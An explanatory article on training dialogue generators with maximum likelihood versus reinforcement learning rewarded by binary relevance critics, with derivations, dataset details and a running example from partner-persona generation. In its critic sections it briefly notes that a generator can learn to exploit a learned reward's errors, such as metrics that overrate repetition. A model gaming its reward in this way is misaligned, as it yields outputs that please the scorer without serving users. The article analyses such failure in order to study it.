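# Binary relevance critics as rewards for training dialogue generators, compared with maximum likelihood

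## How are dialogue generators trained, and why look beyond maximum likelihood?

A dialogue generator is a language model that takes in a context (the conversation so far, plus any profile text about the speakers) and writes the next turn, or response. Developers usually train it on recorded human conversations by maximum likelihood, which means raising the probability of the reference response, the one a person actually gave in that context. Alternatively, they can let the generator write its own responses and train a second model, a relevance critic, to classify whether each response fits. The critic's yes-or-no output then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. In practice, developers start with maximum likelihood even when they use a critic, because scoring responses is only useful once the generator can write passable sentences.

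### The maximum likelihood loss

A generator is a probability distribution over all possible responses. It builds each response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At every step the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, in view of the context and the tokens already written. A program draws one token, appends it and repeats the step until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole response r₁, r₂, …, rₙ in context c is therefore a product:

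P(r | c) = P(r₁ | c) × P(r₂ | c, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | c, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

Maximum likelihood training takes the reference response as r and minimises the negative logarithm of this product, which turns it into a sum over tokens:

L = −[log P(r₁ | c) + log P(r₂ | c, r₁) + … + log P(rₙ | c, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)]

Many papers call L the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the reference has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.02. The whole response then has a probability of 0.008, and the loss is about 4.8 (with natural logarithms). Each training step adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise these three probabilities. The probabilities at each position sum to one, so raising the reference token's probability lowers the combined probability of the other tokens. During training, the model predicts each token from the reference's earlier tokens, even where it would have written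 something else. This procedure is usually called teacher forcing.

### PersonaChat and the one-to-many problem

Much of the research on chit-chat uses the PersonaChat dataset. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, built it by asking crowdworkers to write 1,155 personas, each with at least five short sentences such as "I am a vegetarian" or "I like swimming". They then paired workers at random, gave each one a persona to play and told the two to get to know each other in messages of at most 15 words. This produced 10,907 dialogues with 162,064 utterances. Other workers rewrote the personas to share fewer words with the originals ("I like basketball" might become a line about Michael Jordan), and later papers often report results on both versions. The common split has about 65,000 training instances, each with one context and one reference response. *Faithful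 Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) still uses the dataset, drawing 400 personas from it to test ordinary dialogue.

In one of these dialogues, a worker whose persona mentions skiing and Cheetos is asked whether they watch *Game of Thrones*. The worker replies, "No, I do not have much time for TV." The dataset contains only this reply, although "I've never seen it, is it any good?" would have worked just as well, and so would "I'd rather be out skiing", which arguably makes better use of the persona.

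A single dialogue context has several appropriate responses, which Lee, Lee and Gan (2025) call the one-to-many property in *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs*. They gave five language models an unfinished conversation about a discount honeymoon package, and the models suggested the Maldives, Japan, Fiji, Bali and Hawaii. Those responses differ in meaning, but responses can also differ only in wording. In *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a customer who is told either that the flight from New York to Boston is confirmed or that the JFK to BOS booking has gone through.

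The loss L depends only on the reference's tokens, so on this training example the model gets no credit for giving probability to the skiing reply. In *CORAL*, Santra, Ghadia and colleagues (2022) criticise such training for implicitly assuming that the reference is the only possible response. That is a fair description of one example, but it is less clear how far maximum likelihood penalises good alternatives over a whole dataset, where a similar question may come with a different answer.

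### Dull responses, then and now

The early complaint about maximum likelihood was that it made chatbots boring. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a generator on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and examined its most probable responses. For the question "what is your name", the top response was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.91, compared with −1.55 for "My name is Robert". When asked how old it was, the model again ranked "I don't know" first (−0.79), ahead of "Twenty-five" (−1.64). Li and colleagues attributed this partly to the frequency of "I don't know", which occurs in 0.45% of the sentences in their training data. The phrase also fits almost any question, whereas the probability of a specific answer is split among Robert, John and every other name.

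The model's list did contain specific answers, but they ranked lower. Li and colleagues therefore left the training alone and changed how a response was selected, favouring responses from which the question could be inferred. On Twitter conversations, this raised the number of different two-word sequences per generated word from 0.107 to 0.270, so some of the dullness came from always picking the most probable response. Even so, when Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, let two copies of this improved system talk to each other, one conversation got stuck on "See you later" after three turns.

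Scaling up helped more, without changing the loss. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, trained Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, on 40 billion words of social media conversation. Judges marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the context. The specificity mark was needed because a simple program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" gave replies that made sense 70% of the time, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. Meena averaged 72% across the two marks in live conversations, or 79% with a filter and tuned decoding, compared with 86% for people. Versions of Meena that predicted human replies better also scored higher with the judges. Santra and colleagues likewise describe collapse into bland replies as mainly a problem of smaller models.

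By 2025, "I don't know" was no longer typical of the best models' replies. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people chatted for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time. GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, passed for the human 73% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Finnish version of the test in which judges ended up right about their partner in 17 of 36 games and wrong in 16. These results can't be credited to maximum likelihood alone, since assistants of this kind go through further stages of training.

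The remaining complaint is that models' responses are too similar. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each model they studied. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between responses exceeded 0.8, on a scale where unrelated texts score between 0.1 and 0.2. Comparing the responses with unrelated texts makes this result look stronger than it is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of response pairs with different ideas also exceed 0.8 because they answer the same prompt. Pairs from *Artificial Hivemind* still exceed it two to three times as often, and 80.5% of the 750 metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected involved a river. Prompting alone raised the measured diversity. Models also repeat themselves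 in conversation. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 reused the same supportive tactics at nearly double the human rate, though all three models are now old.

Maximum likelihood seems partly to blame for the sameness, depending on the data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The pretrained model gave varied answers, though it too was trained by maximum likelihood, through next-token prediction on a huge range of text. Two assistants built from it kept only 38% and 34% of that variety in meaning. In the first, nearly all of the loss came at supervised fine-tuning, which is maximum likelihood on example responses, here from only two teacher models. *Annotations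 Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also reports that the more closely fine-tuning fits its examples, the less varied the output. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety, but in the second assistant, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety on grade-school maths problems.

### Sample, score, adjust

Reinforcement learning does not require a target text. The generator, called the policy, samples a response to a context, and a scoring rule gives that response a numerical reward. A policy gradient update then makes the response more probable if the reward was high and less probable if it was low, and the process repeats with another context. The human reference response is used only if the reward depends on it, as it does for Sodhi and colleagues, who reward responses close in meaning to the reference.

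Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts fine-tuning on examples with training on feedback about whole responses. Fine-tuning trains a model token by token towards a particular text, while feedback on whole responses indicates what a better response looks like and which responses to avoid. Lambert is discussing training in which people compare responses and a reward model learns from their choices, which is now a standard part of building an assistant.

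Before such reward models became common, Li and colleagues wrote their 2016 reward by hand. One term rewarded responses that were unlikely to draw a dull reply (they listed eight, including "I have no idea"). Another penalized repeating one's own previous turn, and a third, which carried half the weight, rewarded coherence with the conversation. They started from a generator that already produced plausible responses. Santra and colleagues explain that some help of this kind is necessary because there are so many possible word sequences that random samples would hardly ever contain a valid reply to reward.

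To use a handwritten reward, someone must define a good response as a formula. A relevance critic replaces the formula with a classifier trained on examples to predict which texts belong together.

### Two meanings of "critic"

The word "critic" can be confusing because it already had another meaning in reinforcement learning. In actor-critic algorithms, the critic is a value function. It estimates the expected reward from the policy's current state, such as a half-finished sentence, and the algorithm compares the actual reward with that estimate. Sodhi and colleagues use the word in this sense when they train a critic by Q-learning.

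A relevance critic is a binary classifier that takes a finished response together with some other text and outputs "match" or "no match". This output supplies the reward, while the value function, also called a critic in actor-critic methods, predicts the reward. One system could contain both. Santra and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling their classifier a reward function.

### The running example

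*Partner Personas Generation for Diverse Dialogue Generation* (Hongyuan Lu, Wai Lam, Hong Cheng and Helen Meng, 2021) uses a relevance critic after maximum likelihood training. Its system is designed for a chatbot that has a persona of its own (the self persona) but no profile of a new user. One generator reads the context and the self persona and writes a guess at the user's profile, the partner persona. A second generator reads the context and both personas and writes the response. The two are first trained separately with maximum likelihood on PersonaChat, which includes human-written partner personas. They are then trained jointly with reinforcement learning. A classifier predicts whether the generated persona and response fit each other, and both generators receive a reward or a penalty based on that prediction. The revised version, *Partner Personas Generation for Dialogue Response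 Generation* (2022), keeps this design but replaces GPT-2 with DialoGPT. In one of its test cases, the user mentions liking Metallica. The first generator writes that Metallica is the user's favourite band, and the second replies that it loves Metallica, whereas the reference response expresses a preference for country music.

### The automatic metrics

Four measures recur in experiments on such systems:

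- Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the reference response. It is the exponential of the loss per token, exp(L/n), and comes to 5 in the three-token example above; lower is better.
- BLEU measures how many of the short word sequences in a generated response also occur in the reference, with a deduction for responses that are too short.
- ROUGE measures overlap with the reference too; the variant in the 2022 paper, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.
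- Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total generated. "I do not know" and "I do not care" together have five different words out of eight, a Distinct-1 of 0.625.

Perplexity, BLEU and ROUGE all depend on the single reference, so the one-to-many problem also affects evaluation. The skiing reply shares almost no words with the recorded one, so it would get almost no credit. Li and colleagues left BLEU and perplexity out of their 2016 experiments because their system was not meant to predict the most probable response.

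Distinct-n needs no reference, but it measures variety in wording, not meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of two sentences about heavy rain that say the same thing with almost no words in common. When Karouzos and colleagues compared Olmo 3's story writing before and after post-training, a measure closely related to Distinct-n rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in one assistant, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

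## How is a relevance critic trained, and what does its score measure?

Training a relevance critic requires both matching and mismatched pairs of texts. A dialogue dataset contains only matching pairs, because each recorded response belongs to its own conversation and speaker. Developers usually create the mismatched pairs by shuffling the data, which avoids labelling by hand. How they shuffle it determines what the critic's score measures.

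### Swapping the responses

Lu and colleagues take two PersonaChat instances, A and B, and keep only the self persona s and the reference response r from each. These two pairs are the positive examples, with the label L = 1. Exchanging the responses gives two negative pairs, with L = 0:

- matching: (s_A, r_A) and (s_B, r_B)
- mismatched: (s_A, r_B) and (s_B, r_A)

Suppose A's persona includes "I am a vegetarian" and A's response is "I mostly cook lentils", while B's persona includes "I drive a truck" and B's response is "I was on the road all night". Swapping the responses pairs the truck driver's persona with "I mostly cook lentils" and the vegetarian's persona with "I was on the road all night". A vegetarian could easily say the latter, but the pair still gets the label 0.

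The roughly 65,000 training instances give about 130,000 pairs, half of them matching. Lu and colleagues use these to fine-tune DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, as a classifier that outputs a probability P that the pair matches. The loss is binary cross-entropy:

−L log P − (1 − L) log(1 − P)

If the critic gives a probability of 0.9 that a pair is true, the loss is about 0.1 for a true pair and 2.3 for a swapped one. Training takes one pass through the data, about an hour on a single graphics card. The critic's parameters then stay fixed while the generators learn.

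Each instance probably takes part in one swap, since the total is 130,000. Every response and every persona would then appear once in a matching pair and once in a mismatched one. The length or grammar of a response therefore couldn't help predict the label, so the critic would have to learn from the response and persona together.

Santra and colleagues train the critic for CORAL on conversations instead of personas. They treat every turn in a dialogue as the response to the turns before it. For each true pair, they also make four false ones by pairing the context with random utterances from other dialogues. They try two classifiers, BERT and ESIM. BERT is the larger model from which DistilBERT was distilled, and ESIM is an older recurrent network that compares the words of the context and the response. Such classifiers come from response retrieval, where a system picks its reply from a set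 of existing ones.

### What an ideal critic learns

L records whether the response and the persona came from the same speaker. Lu and colleagues interpret it as showing whether the response is relevant to the persona. Working out what a critic with unlimited data and capacity would learn helps show how the two are related.

If a fraction q of the training examples that combine persona s with response r are true pairs, the critic's average loss on those examples is −q log P − (1 − q) log(1 − P), where P is its score. This loss is lowest when P = q, so the ideal score is the share of true pairs among those examples.

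True pairs occur with probability p(s) × p(r|s), where p(r|s) is how often people with persona s give response r. In a swapped pair, the response comes from some other speaker, so the probability is p(s) × p(r), where p(r) is how often the response occurs overall. With equal numbers of both, p(s) cancels:

P = p(r|s) / [p(r|s) + p(r)]

The odds of a match are P/(1 − P), and their logarithm is:

log[P/(1 − P)] = log[p(r|s)/p(r)]

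The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information of s and r. It is positive if the response is more common with this persona than in general, zero if the persona makes no difference and negative if the response is less common with it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) includes a general version of this result, in which unequal numbers of true and random pairs add a constant. With k random negatives for each true pair, the constant is −log k:

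log[P/(1 − P)] = log[p(r|s)/p(r)] − log k

This formula is well known from word2vec, a method that learns numerical representations of words by distinguishing real pairs of neighbouring words from random pairs. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) derives it for word2vec, and *Towards a Better Understanding of Predict and Count Models* (2015) credits Levy and Goldberg with the shifted version of mutual information. The shift is easy to undo using the ratio of the sample sizes, as *Neural Methods for Point-wise Dependency Estimation* (2020) does when it trains a classifier of this kind to estimate p(r|s)/p(r).

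The table shows the formula's results for four invented responses, with one negative per true pair, as in Lu and colleagues' critic, and with four negatives, as in CORAL (where s would be the conversation).

| Response | Frequency with this persona | Frequency overall | Ratio | Score, one negative | Score, four negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
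| Specific and rare | 0.00002 | 0.000001 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Bland | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Ill-fitting | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The bland response is five times as probable as the first specific one for this persona, so a generator trained by maximum likelihood would produce it more often. But the critic scores the specific response much higher. It gives the same score to a response that is a hundred times rarer, because the score depends only on the ratio.

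With balanced pairs, a bland response scores 0.5, the boundary between "match" and "no match", so small errors in a real critic would determine how it is classified. With four negatives per true pair, a response would pass a cut-off of 0.5 only if it were more than four times as common with this text as it is overall.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(r|s)/p(r) equals p(s|r)/p(s), so a response scores highly if it makes the persona easier to guess. Li and colleagues used the same idea in 2015 to discourage replies such as "I don't know".

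A real critic can only approximate these scores, because almost every pair of persona and response is unique and the critic has to generalise from similar pairs.

### What the score leaves out

Nothing in this training teaches the critic about fluency. People wrote all the responses, in the mismatched pairs as well as the matching ones, so bad grammar never signals a mismatch. (Selection critics, which see machine-written alternatives, can learn such signals.)

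Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, measured how often classifiers still accepted valid responses after the text was damaged. Their classifier, DEB, is a BERT model trained on hundreds of millions of Reddit exchanges and then on everyday conversations, with randomly chosen responses as negative examples in both stages. It accepted 87.9% of the intact responses, 69.3% when the words were jumbled, and 60.1% when only the nouns were kept. DEB was therefore somewhat sensitive to grammar, probably in part because its Reddit training also included predicting missing words. A simpler classifier built on BERT accepted 93.5% of the original responses and 80.4% when their words were in reverse order.

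The score doesn't measure truth either, because p(r|s) reflects what people say, whether or not it is correct. "Beethoven wrote *The Four Seasons*" and "Vivaldi wrote *The Four Seasons*" both suit a persona that loves classical music. A critic might learn to prefer the second if people say it more often, but the labels contain no other information about which statement is correct.

Lu and colleagues' critic also can't check a response against earlier turns, because its only inputs are a persona and a response. "I mostly cook lentils" matches the vegetarian persona even if the user has just asked about siblings or the chatbot has already said it twice.

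It helps that CORAL's critic takes the conversation as input, but a response can be on topic and still be wrong. Santra and colleagues examined 25 responses from their best generator on each of two datasets, one of everyday conversations and one of technical support for the Ubuntu operating system. Only one of the 50 was off topic, but seven were relevant but incorrect as a next turn, and in three more the wrong speaker seemed to be answering. Santra and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the reward's focus on topical relevance and coherence with the context.

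### Accuracy, and a change of persona

Lu and colleagues report that their critic classifies about 75% of test pairs correctly. When they trained it on partner personas instead of self personas, accuracy fell to about 60%. Guessing on balanced pairs would give 50%.

Even a perfect critic would be well below 100% accurate, because many responses reveal nothing about the speaker. "Hi, how are you today?" goes with any persona, so the critic can only guess whether the pair is true. If half of all responses were like this and the critic classified the other half perfectly, its accuracy would be 75%. By the same reasoning, 60% accuracy would mean that only a fifth of responses were informative. These shares are illustrative, but they fit Lu and colleagues' explanation that the gap arises because people talk less about their partner than about themselves.

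As a rough comparison, DEB classified 78.6% of PersonaChat pairs correctly without training on that dataset, though it reads the conversation instead of a persona.

Lu and colleagues chose the more accurate critic, which was trained on self personas. During reinforcement learning, however, they gave it the generated partner persona with the generated response. The critic had learned to judge whether the person described could have written the response, but its score was now used to measure whether the response suits that person as a listener.

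The critic can't use the format of the text to tell a self persona from a partner persona, because both are written in the first person. Suppose the partner persona is "I am an army ranger". "How long have you been serving?" would be a good response from the chatbot, but rangers seldom ask other people that, so a critic trained on self personas is unlikely to accept it. The critic will probably accept "I am in the army", because a ranger would say it, even though in this system the user is the ranger and the chatbot is speaking.

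The examples in the 2022 paper show this pattern. All four generated responses give the chatbot a trait that the first generator had guessed for the user. One is the Metallica reply. To a user who cooks with home-grown food, the chatbot mentions "a small garden in my home", and to the army ranger it calls itself "a general in the army". The fourth user mentions 8 dogs, 7 cats and 17 birds, which the first generator turned into a dog and two cats, and the chatbot then says it has a dog and a cat. We would expect this if the critic rewarded the generator for speaking as the person described. But the evidence is weak, because Lu and colleagues selected the examples and don't show what the same generators wrote before reinforcement learning. People also often respond to a new acquaintance by mentioning something they have in common, which could explain the same pattern.

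The choice is defensible because a critic with 60% accuracy gives a very noisy reward, and because shared interests mean that the two questions often have the same answer. Lu and colleagues describe the choice as empirical, but they give generation results only for the critic trained on self personas, so it is unclear how much the mismatch harms generation.

The critic is trained on human-written text but scores generated text, on which it may make different errors. A generator can learn to exploit these errors, which is a problem for any learned reward.

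### False negatives

Random pairing sometimes produces a good match, which is still labeled 0. *word2vec Explained* (2014) states the assumption behind this labeling, that all random pairs are incorrect.

Sai and colleagues checked how often a random response is irrelevant to a conversation. They drew random responses from other contexts, avoiding short ones that might fit anywhere, and asked people to judge 500 of them. The judges confirmed that 95% were irrelevant. The share is probably lower for Lu and colleagues' swapped pairs, because their paper doesn't mention excluding short responses and a persona restricts the next response less than a conversation does.

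For the ideal critic, false negatives are not really errors, because the frequency p(r) already includes all the other speakers for whom the response would be suitable. This is why widely usable responses score near 0.5. False negatives still limit measured accuracy, and in a finite dataset they may also train the critic to reject a particular good match.

### Word overlap and harder negatives

Random negatives also tend to be too easy. A response from another conversation is usually about something else, so a critic can do well by checking whether the response shares words or a topic with the dialogue context.

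To test for this shortcut, Sai and colleagues built DailyDialog++, an extension of the DailyDialog collection of everyday conversations. Annotators wrote five additional relevant responses for each of 19,071 contexts. For each of 11,429 of these contexts, they also wrote five irrelevant responses designed to include words from the context or related ones. In one conversation, a speaker boasts of doing 30 push-ups a minute and calls it "a piece of cake". The irrelevant responses include "Push up the window and look out for a minute" and an offer of a piece of cake before the gym.

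The table shows how accurately DEB separated relevant responses from each kind of negative, depending on which negatives Sai and colleagues used in its final stage of training.

| Negatives in training | Accuracy with random negatives | Accuracy with adversarial negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Random only | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| Adversarial only | 86.2% | 82.0% |
| Both | 88.7% | 92.7% |

The drop from 88.3% to 66.8% suggests that DEB relied heavily on overlap. Reddit training alone did little to fix this, since before the final stage DEB reached 84.2% with random negatives but only 59.8% with adversarial ones. Adding just 1% of the adversarial negatives (500 responses from 100 contexts) to the training data raised the share of adversarial negatives that DEB correctly rejected from 45.6% to 70.9%.

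Harder negatives also change what the score measures. The ideal critic compares how often a response occurs in true pairs with how often it occurs in the negatives. If the negatives are random, this comparison gives the mutual information. If annotators write the negatives around words from the context, true and negative responses share a topic, so the critic has to use some other difference. A critic trained only on such negatives may get worse at detecting plainly irrelevant responses. When Sai and colleagues trained the simpler BERT classifier from the word-order test on adversarial negatives alone, it fell from 74.7% to 60.5% on random negatives. Training on both kinds of negatives avoided nearly all of this loss.

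Handwritten negatives are expensive, but language models can now write them. In *DRE*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write relevant and adversarial responses for PersonaChat and Topical-Chat, a dataset of conversations based on supplied facts. Annotators approved more than 98% of the 1,200 responses they checked, and generating the data cost about $1,000.

A related shortcut is to repeat the conversation. If all of a critic's negatives come from other dialogues, its training never includes a copied line with the label 0. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, give this as a reason why learned metrics may overrate repetition. They tested UniEval, a trained model with about 800 million parameters, on responses that repeated the previous utterance, either alone or in front of the human response. On DailyDialog,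 UniEval failed to rank the human response above the repetitive one in 76% of cases. On Topical-Chat, which has longer responses and supplied UniEval's training data, it failed in 4% of cases.

### Language models as yes-or-no judges

Now that large language models follow instructions well, developers can describe the criterion in a prompt and ask a model for a judgement instead of using negative pairs.

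*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses such judgements as rewards for training simulated patients, students and chat partners. The judge takes a reference text and a new utterance and outputs 1 if they are consistent and 0 if not. In one version of the reward, the reference text is the prompt that describes the persona, much as in Lu and colleagues' critic. In another, the judge compares the utterance with each earlier turn by the same speaker, and a single contradiction reduces the utterance's score to 0. This second version detects contradictions with earlier turns, which a persona-response critic misses. Abdulhai and colleagues chose a prompted model as the judge because they expected pretrained classifiers to overlook subtle contradictions.

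*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) prompts a model to act as a judge. The judge receives a personality profile, the dialogue context and the response, and rates their consistency from 1 to 5. The prompt lists the speaker's aims, relationship to the other person and use of language as things to consider. Changing the criterion only takes a new prompt, whereas a trained critic would need new training pairs. But the judge's rating has no statistical definition like the ratio above, and what it measures depends on how the model interprets the prompt.

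A small trained critic can be more accurate than a prompted judge. On DailyDialog++, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly rejected 97.4% of adversarial responses but accepted only 80.4% of valid ones, for an overall accuracy of 88.9%. Gemini and Claude 3 were almost as strict. A classifier based on DistilBERT, the small model that Lu and colleagues used, accepted 91.8% of valid responses and rejected 90.3% of adversarial ones, for an overall accuracy of 91.1%. The small model had the advantage of training on the same dataset, and the large ones are now old. But as a critic, that version of GPT-4 would have penalised the generator for about a fifth of its valid responses.

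Prompted models did better when Vasselli and colleagues compared scores with human ratings of relevance, using a rank correlation where 1 means identical order. On DailyDialog, GPT-4o reached 0.63, compared with 0.38 for UniEval and 0.16 for a classifier trained to distinguish real Reddit replies from random ones. That classifier is effectively a relevance critic, though DailyDialog was very different from its training data. GPT-4o was also much less vulnerable to repetition, failing to prefer the human response in only 5% to 6% of cases on DailyDialog.

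One argument for using a language model as a judge is that checking a response is easier than writing one. Abdulhai and colleagues make this argument, as does *Locomo-Plus* (2026), a benchmark of conversational memory. Two different judge models gave similar scores on that benchmark. In *RECOM* (2026), three judge models agreed closely on the relevance of answers to Reddit questions, with a reliability of 0.90 out of 1. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

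How often a judge agrees with people varies with the task. *SimXAI* (2026) tested a judge on conversations in which a system explains an AI model's predictions. The judge agreed with human annotators more than 80% of the time on whether an answer was coherent in context. Agreement on whether a question depended on the earlier conversation was around 90% when the predictions concerned sentiment, but 77% when they concerned heart rate. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) considered rewarding responses for matching the intention and style of the human reference, but dropped both criteria because its judge agreed poorly with human raters.

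## How does a yes-or-no verdict change the generator?

A cut-off at 0.5 turns a relevance critic's score into a yes or a no. This verdict doesn't indicate which words to change, so reinforcement learning changes the probability of the whole response the generator has just written.

### The policy gradient

Let R(r) be the reward for response r in context c. Training aims to maximise the generator's average reward,

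J = Σ P(r | c) R(r),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Only P depends on the generator's parameters, so the gradient is

∇J = Σ R(r) ∇P(r | c).

There are far too many responses to compute this sum. But ∇P equals P × ∇log P (the usual rule for the derivative of a logarithm), which gives

∇J = Σ P(r | c) × R(r) ∇log P(r | c).

This is the average of R(r) ∇log P(r | c) over responses drawn from the generator itself. A single sampled response therefore gives an estimate that is correct on average, though very noisy. The REINFORCE update adds a small multiple of this estimate to the parameters θ, where η is the learning rate:

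θ ← θ + η R(r) ∇log P(r | c)

If r were the reference response and the reward were 1, this update would be an ordinary maximum likelihood step. Since log P is a sum over tokens, every token in the response gets the same reward, even if a single word made the response irrelevant. The update doesn't use the critic's gradient, so the reward can jump from −1 to +1 with no slope in between.

### One reward for two generators

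In the partner-persona system, one generator writes a persona p̂ from the self persona s and the context c, and the other writes a response r̂ from all three. The probability of getting this particular pair is a product:

P(p̂, r̂ | s, c) = P(p̂ | s, c) × P(r̂ | s, p̂, c)

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and each generator's parameters affect only one of its terms. The policy gradient for the whole system therefore splits into two updates with the same reward:

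- persona generator: R ∇log P(p̂ | s, c)
- response generator: R ∇log P(r̂ | s, p̂, c)

Lu and colleagues use these updates with R = +1 if the critic accepts the pair and R = −1 if it doesn't. (Their formulas have a minus sign because they give the gradient of a loss, which the optimiser subtracts.) If the critic accepts the Metallica persona together with "I love metallica!", the update makes both texts more probable.

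Lu and colleagues trained the persona generator further because it writes a complete profile, much of which may be useless for the next turn, and the reward should favour profiles that help. They trained the response generator further because it had been trained only on human-written partner personas and needed training on generated ones, which contain mistakes.

With a shared reward, one generator can be penalised for the other's mistake. If a good guess about the user leads to an irrelevant response, the persona generator gets −1 as well. This averages out over many samples, because a useful persona leads to accepted responses more often. The critic also receives neither the conversation nor the user's real profile, and more samples don't correct for that. A wrong guess followed by a response that fits it gets +1, so the reward favours consistent pairs, whether or not the persona is true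 of the user.

Before reinforcement learning, both generators train by maximum likelihood for two passes through the data, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The rate then drops to 5 × 10⁻⁶. Adam updates the parameters after every 20 training instances, and the critic stays frozen. Lu and colleagues check the generators on validation data every 50 updates, stop early, and keep the version with the lowest validation loss. Reinforcement learning takes about 15 hours on one graphics card. Their plot of perplexity during this stage covers only about 6,000 instances, or 300 updates. If the validation loss is the usual cross-entropy, the human reference responses still determine when training stops.

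Multiplying either generator's reward by 10 slightly reduced performance, and larger factors made the responses worse. The cause is unclear. Adam divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so a constant factor should mostly cancel. Under plain gradient descent, a tenfold reward would have the same effect as a tenfold learning rate, which would easily explain the result. Lu and colleagues give no figures or explanation for this test.

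### What +1 and −1 do to the probabilities

A reward of +1 trains the generator to imitate its own sample, while a reward of −1 moves it away from the sample without showing what should replace it.

A generator computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. When it samples a token that had probability p, the update changes that token's logit in proportion to R(1 − p) and the logit of every other token v in proportion to −R p_v, where p_v is v's probability. The table shows the effect of one unusually large step (η = 1, applied directly to the logits) on a generator that has written "I have a" and is choosing among three words.

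| Sampled token and reward | dog | cat | truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "dog", +1 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| "dog", −1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| "truck", −1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

When "dog" gets −1, "cat" gains most of the lost probability because the generator already gave it a higher probability than "truck", even though the verdict contains no evidence that the user has a cat.

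Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) later studied the two halves of this reward separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained two language models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. In some runs they used only the correct answers, and in others only the wrong ones. They measured how often a model solved a test problem in one attempt, and how often at least one of 256 attempts succeeded, which requires some variety among the attempts.

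Rewarding only correct samples raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-attempt accuracy from 63.2% to 74.1%, but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts from 96.9% to 91.2%. Penalizing only wrong samples gave 75.7% and 96.9%. Zhu and colleagues explain that penalties shift probability to alternatives that were already plausible under the model, and that they end once the model no longer makes the mistake. Keeping the penalties at full strength and multiplying the positive rewards by 0.1 gave 76.6% and 96.7%.

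In the last row of the table above, however, penalising "truck", which was already unlikely, makes only "dog" more likely, and even "cat" loses probability. Negative rewards therefore preserve variety when they are given to common responses, but can reduce it when they are given to rare ones.

Real generators also share parameters between responses. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves for language-model agents that when the gradients of different responses are similar and the penalised responses dominate, the update lowers the probability of every sampled response, including the good ones. This condition could easily hold in chit-chat, where relevant and irrelevant replies share much of their wording.

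Later experiments partly support Zhu and colleagues. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also finds that training on positive samples alone quickly reduces entropy (how spread out the model's probabilities are), while negative samples maintain it, and concludes that training needs both. In *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), the balance between positive and negative updates again controlled entropy, but entropy did not correlate with learning speed or with success over 100 attempts, so high entropy alone is weak evidence that a model has kept useful variety.

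These results all come from tasks with checkable answers, and Zhu and colleagues recommend their weighting for models that already have strong knowledge of the task. A dialogue generator trained to avoid one irrelevant reply may start producing another.

### Reward coding and baselines

Developers could code the verdict as 1 for yes and 0 for no, instead of ±1. An irrelevant response would then cause no update, and would lose probability only when accepted responses gained it. On average, the two codings still push the generator in the same direction.

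The reason is that probabilities always sum to one, so the average of ∇log P over the generator's own samples is zero:

Σ P(r | c) ∇log P(r | c) = Σ ∇P(r | c) = ∇1 = 0

Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. If V is the verdict coded as 0 or 1, the ±1 reward is 2(V − 0.5), which is equivalent to using the 0/1 reward with a baseline of 0.5 and twice the step size.

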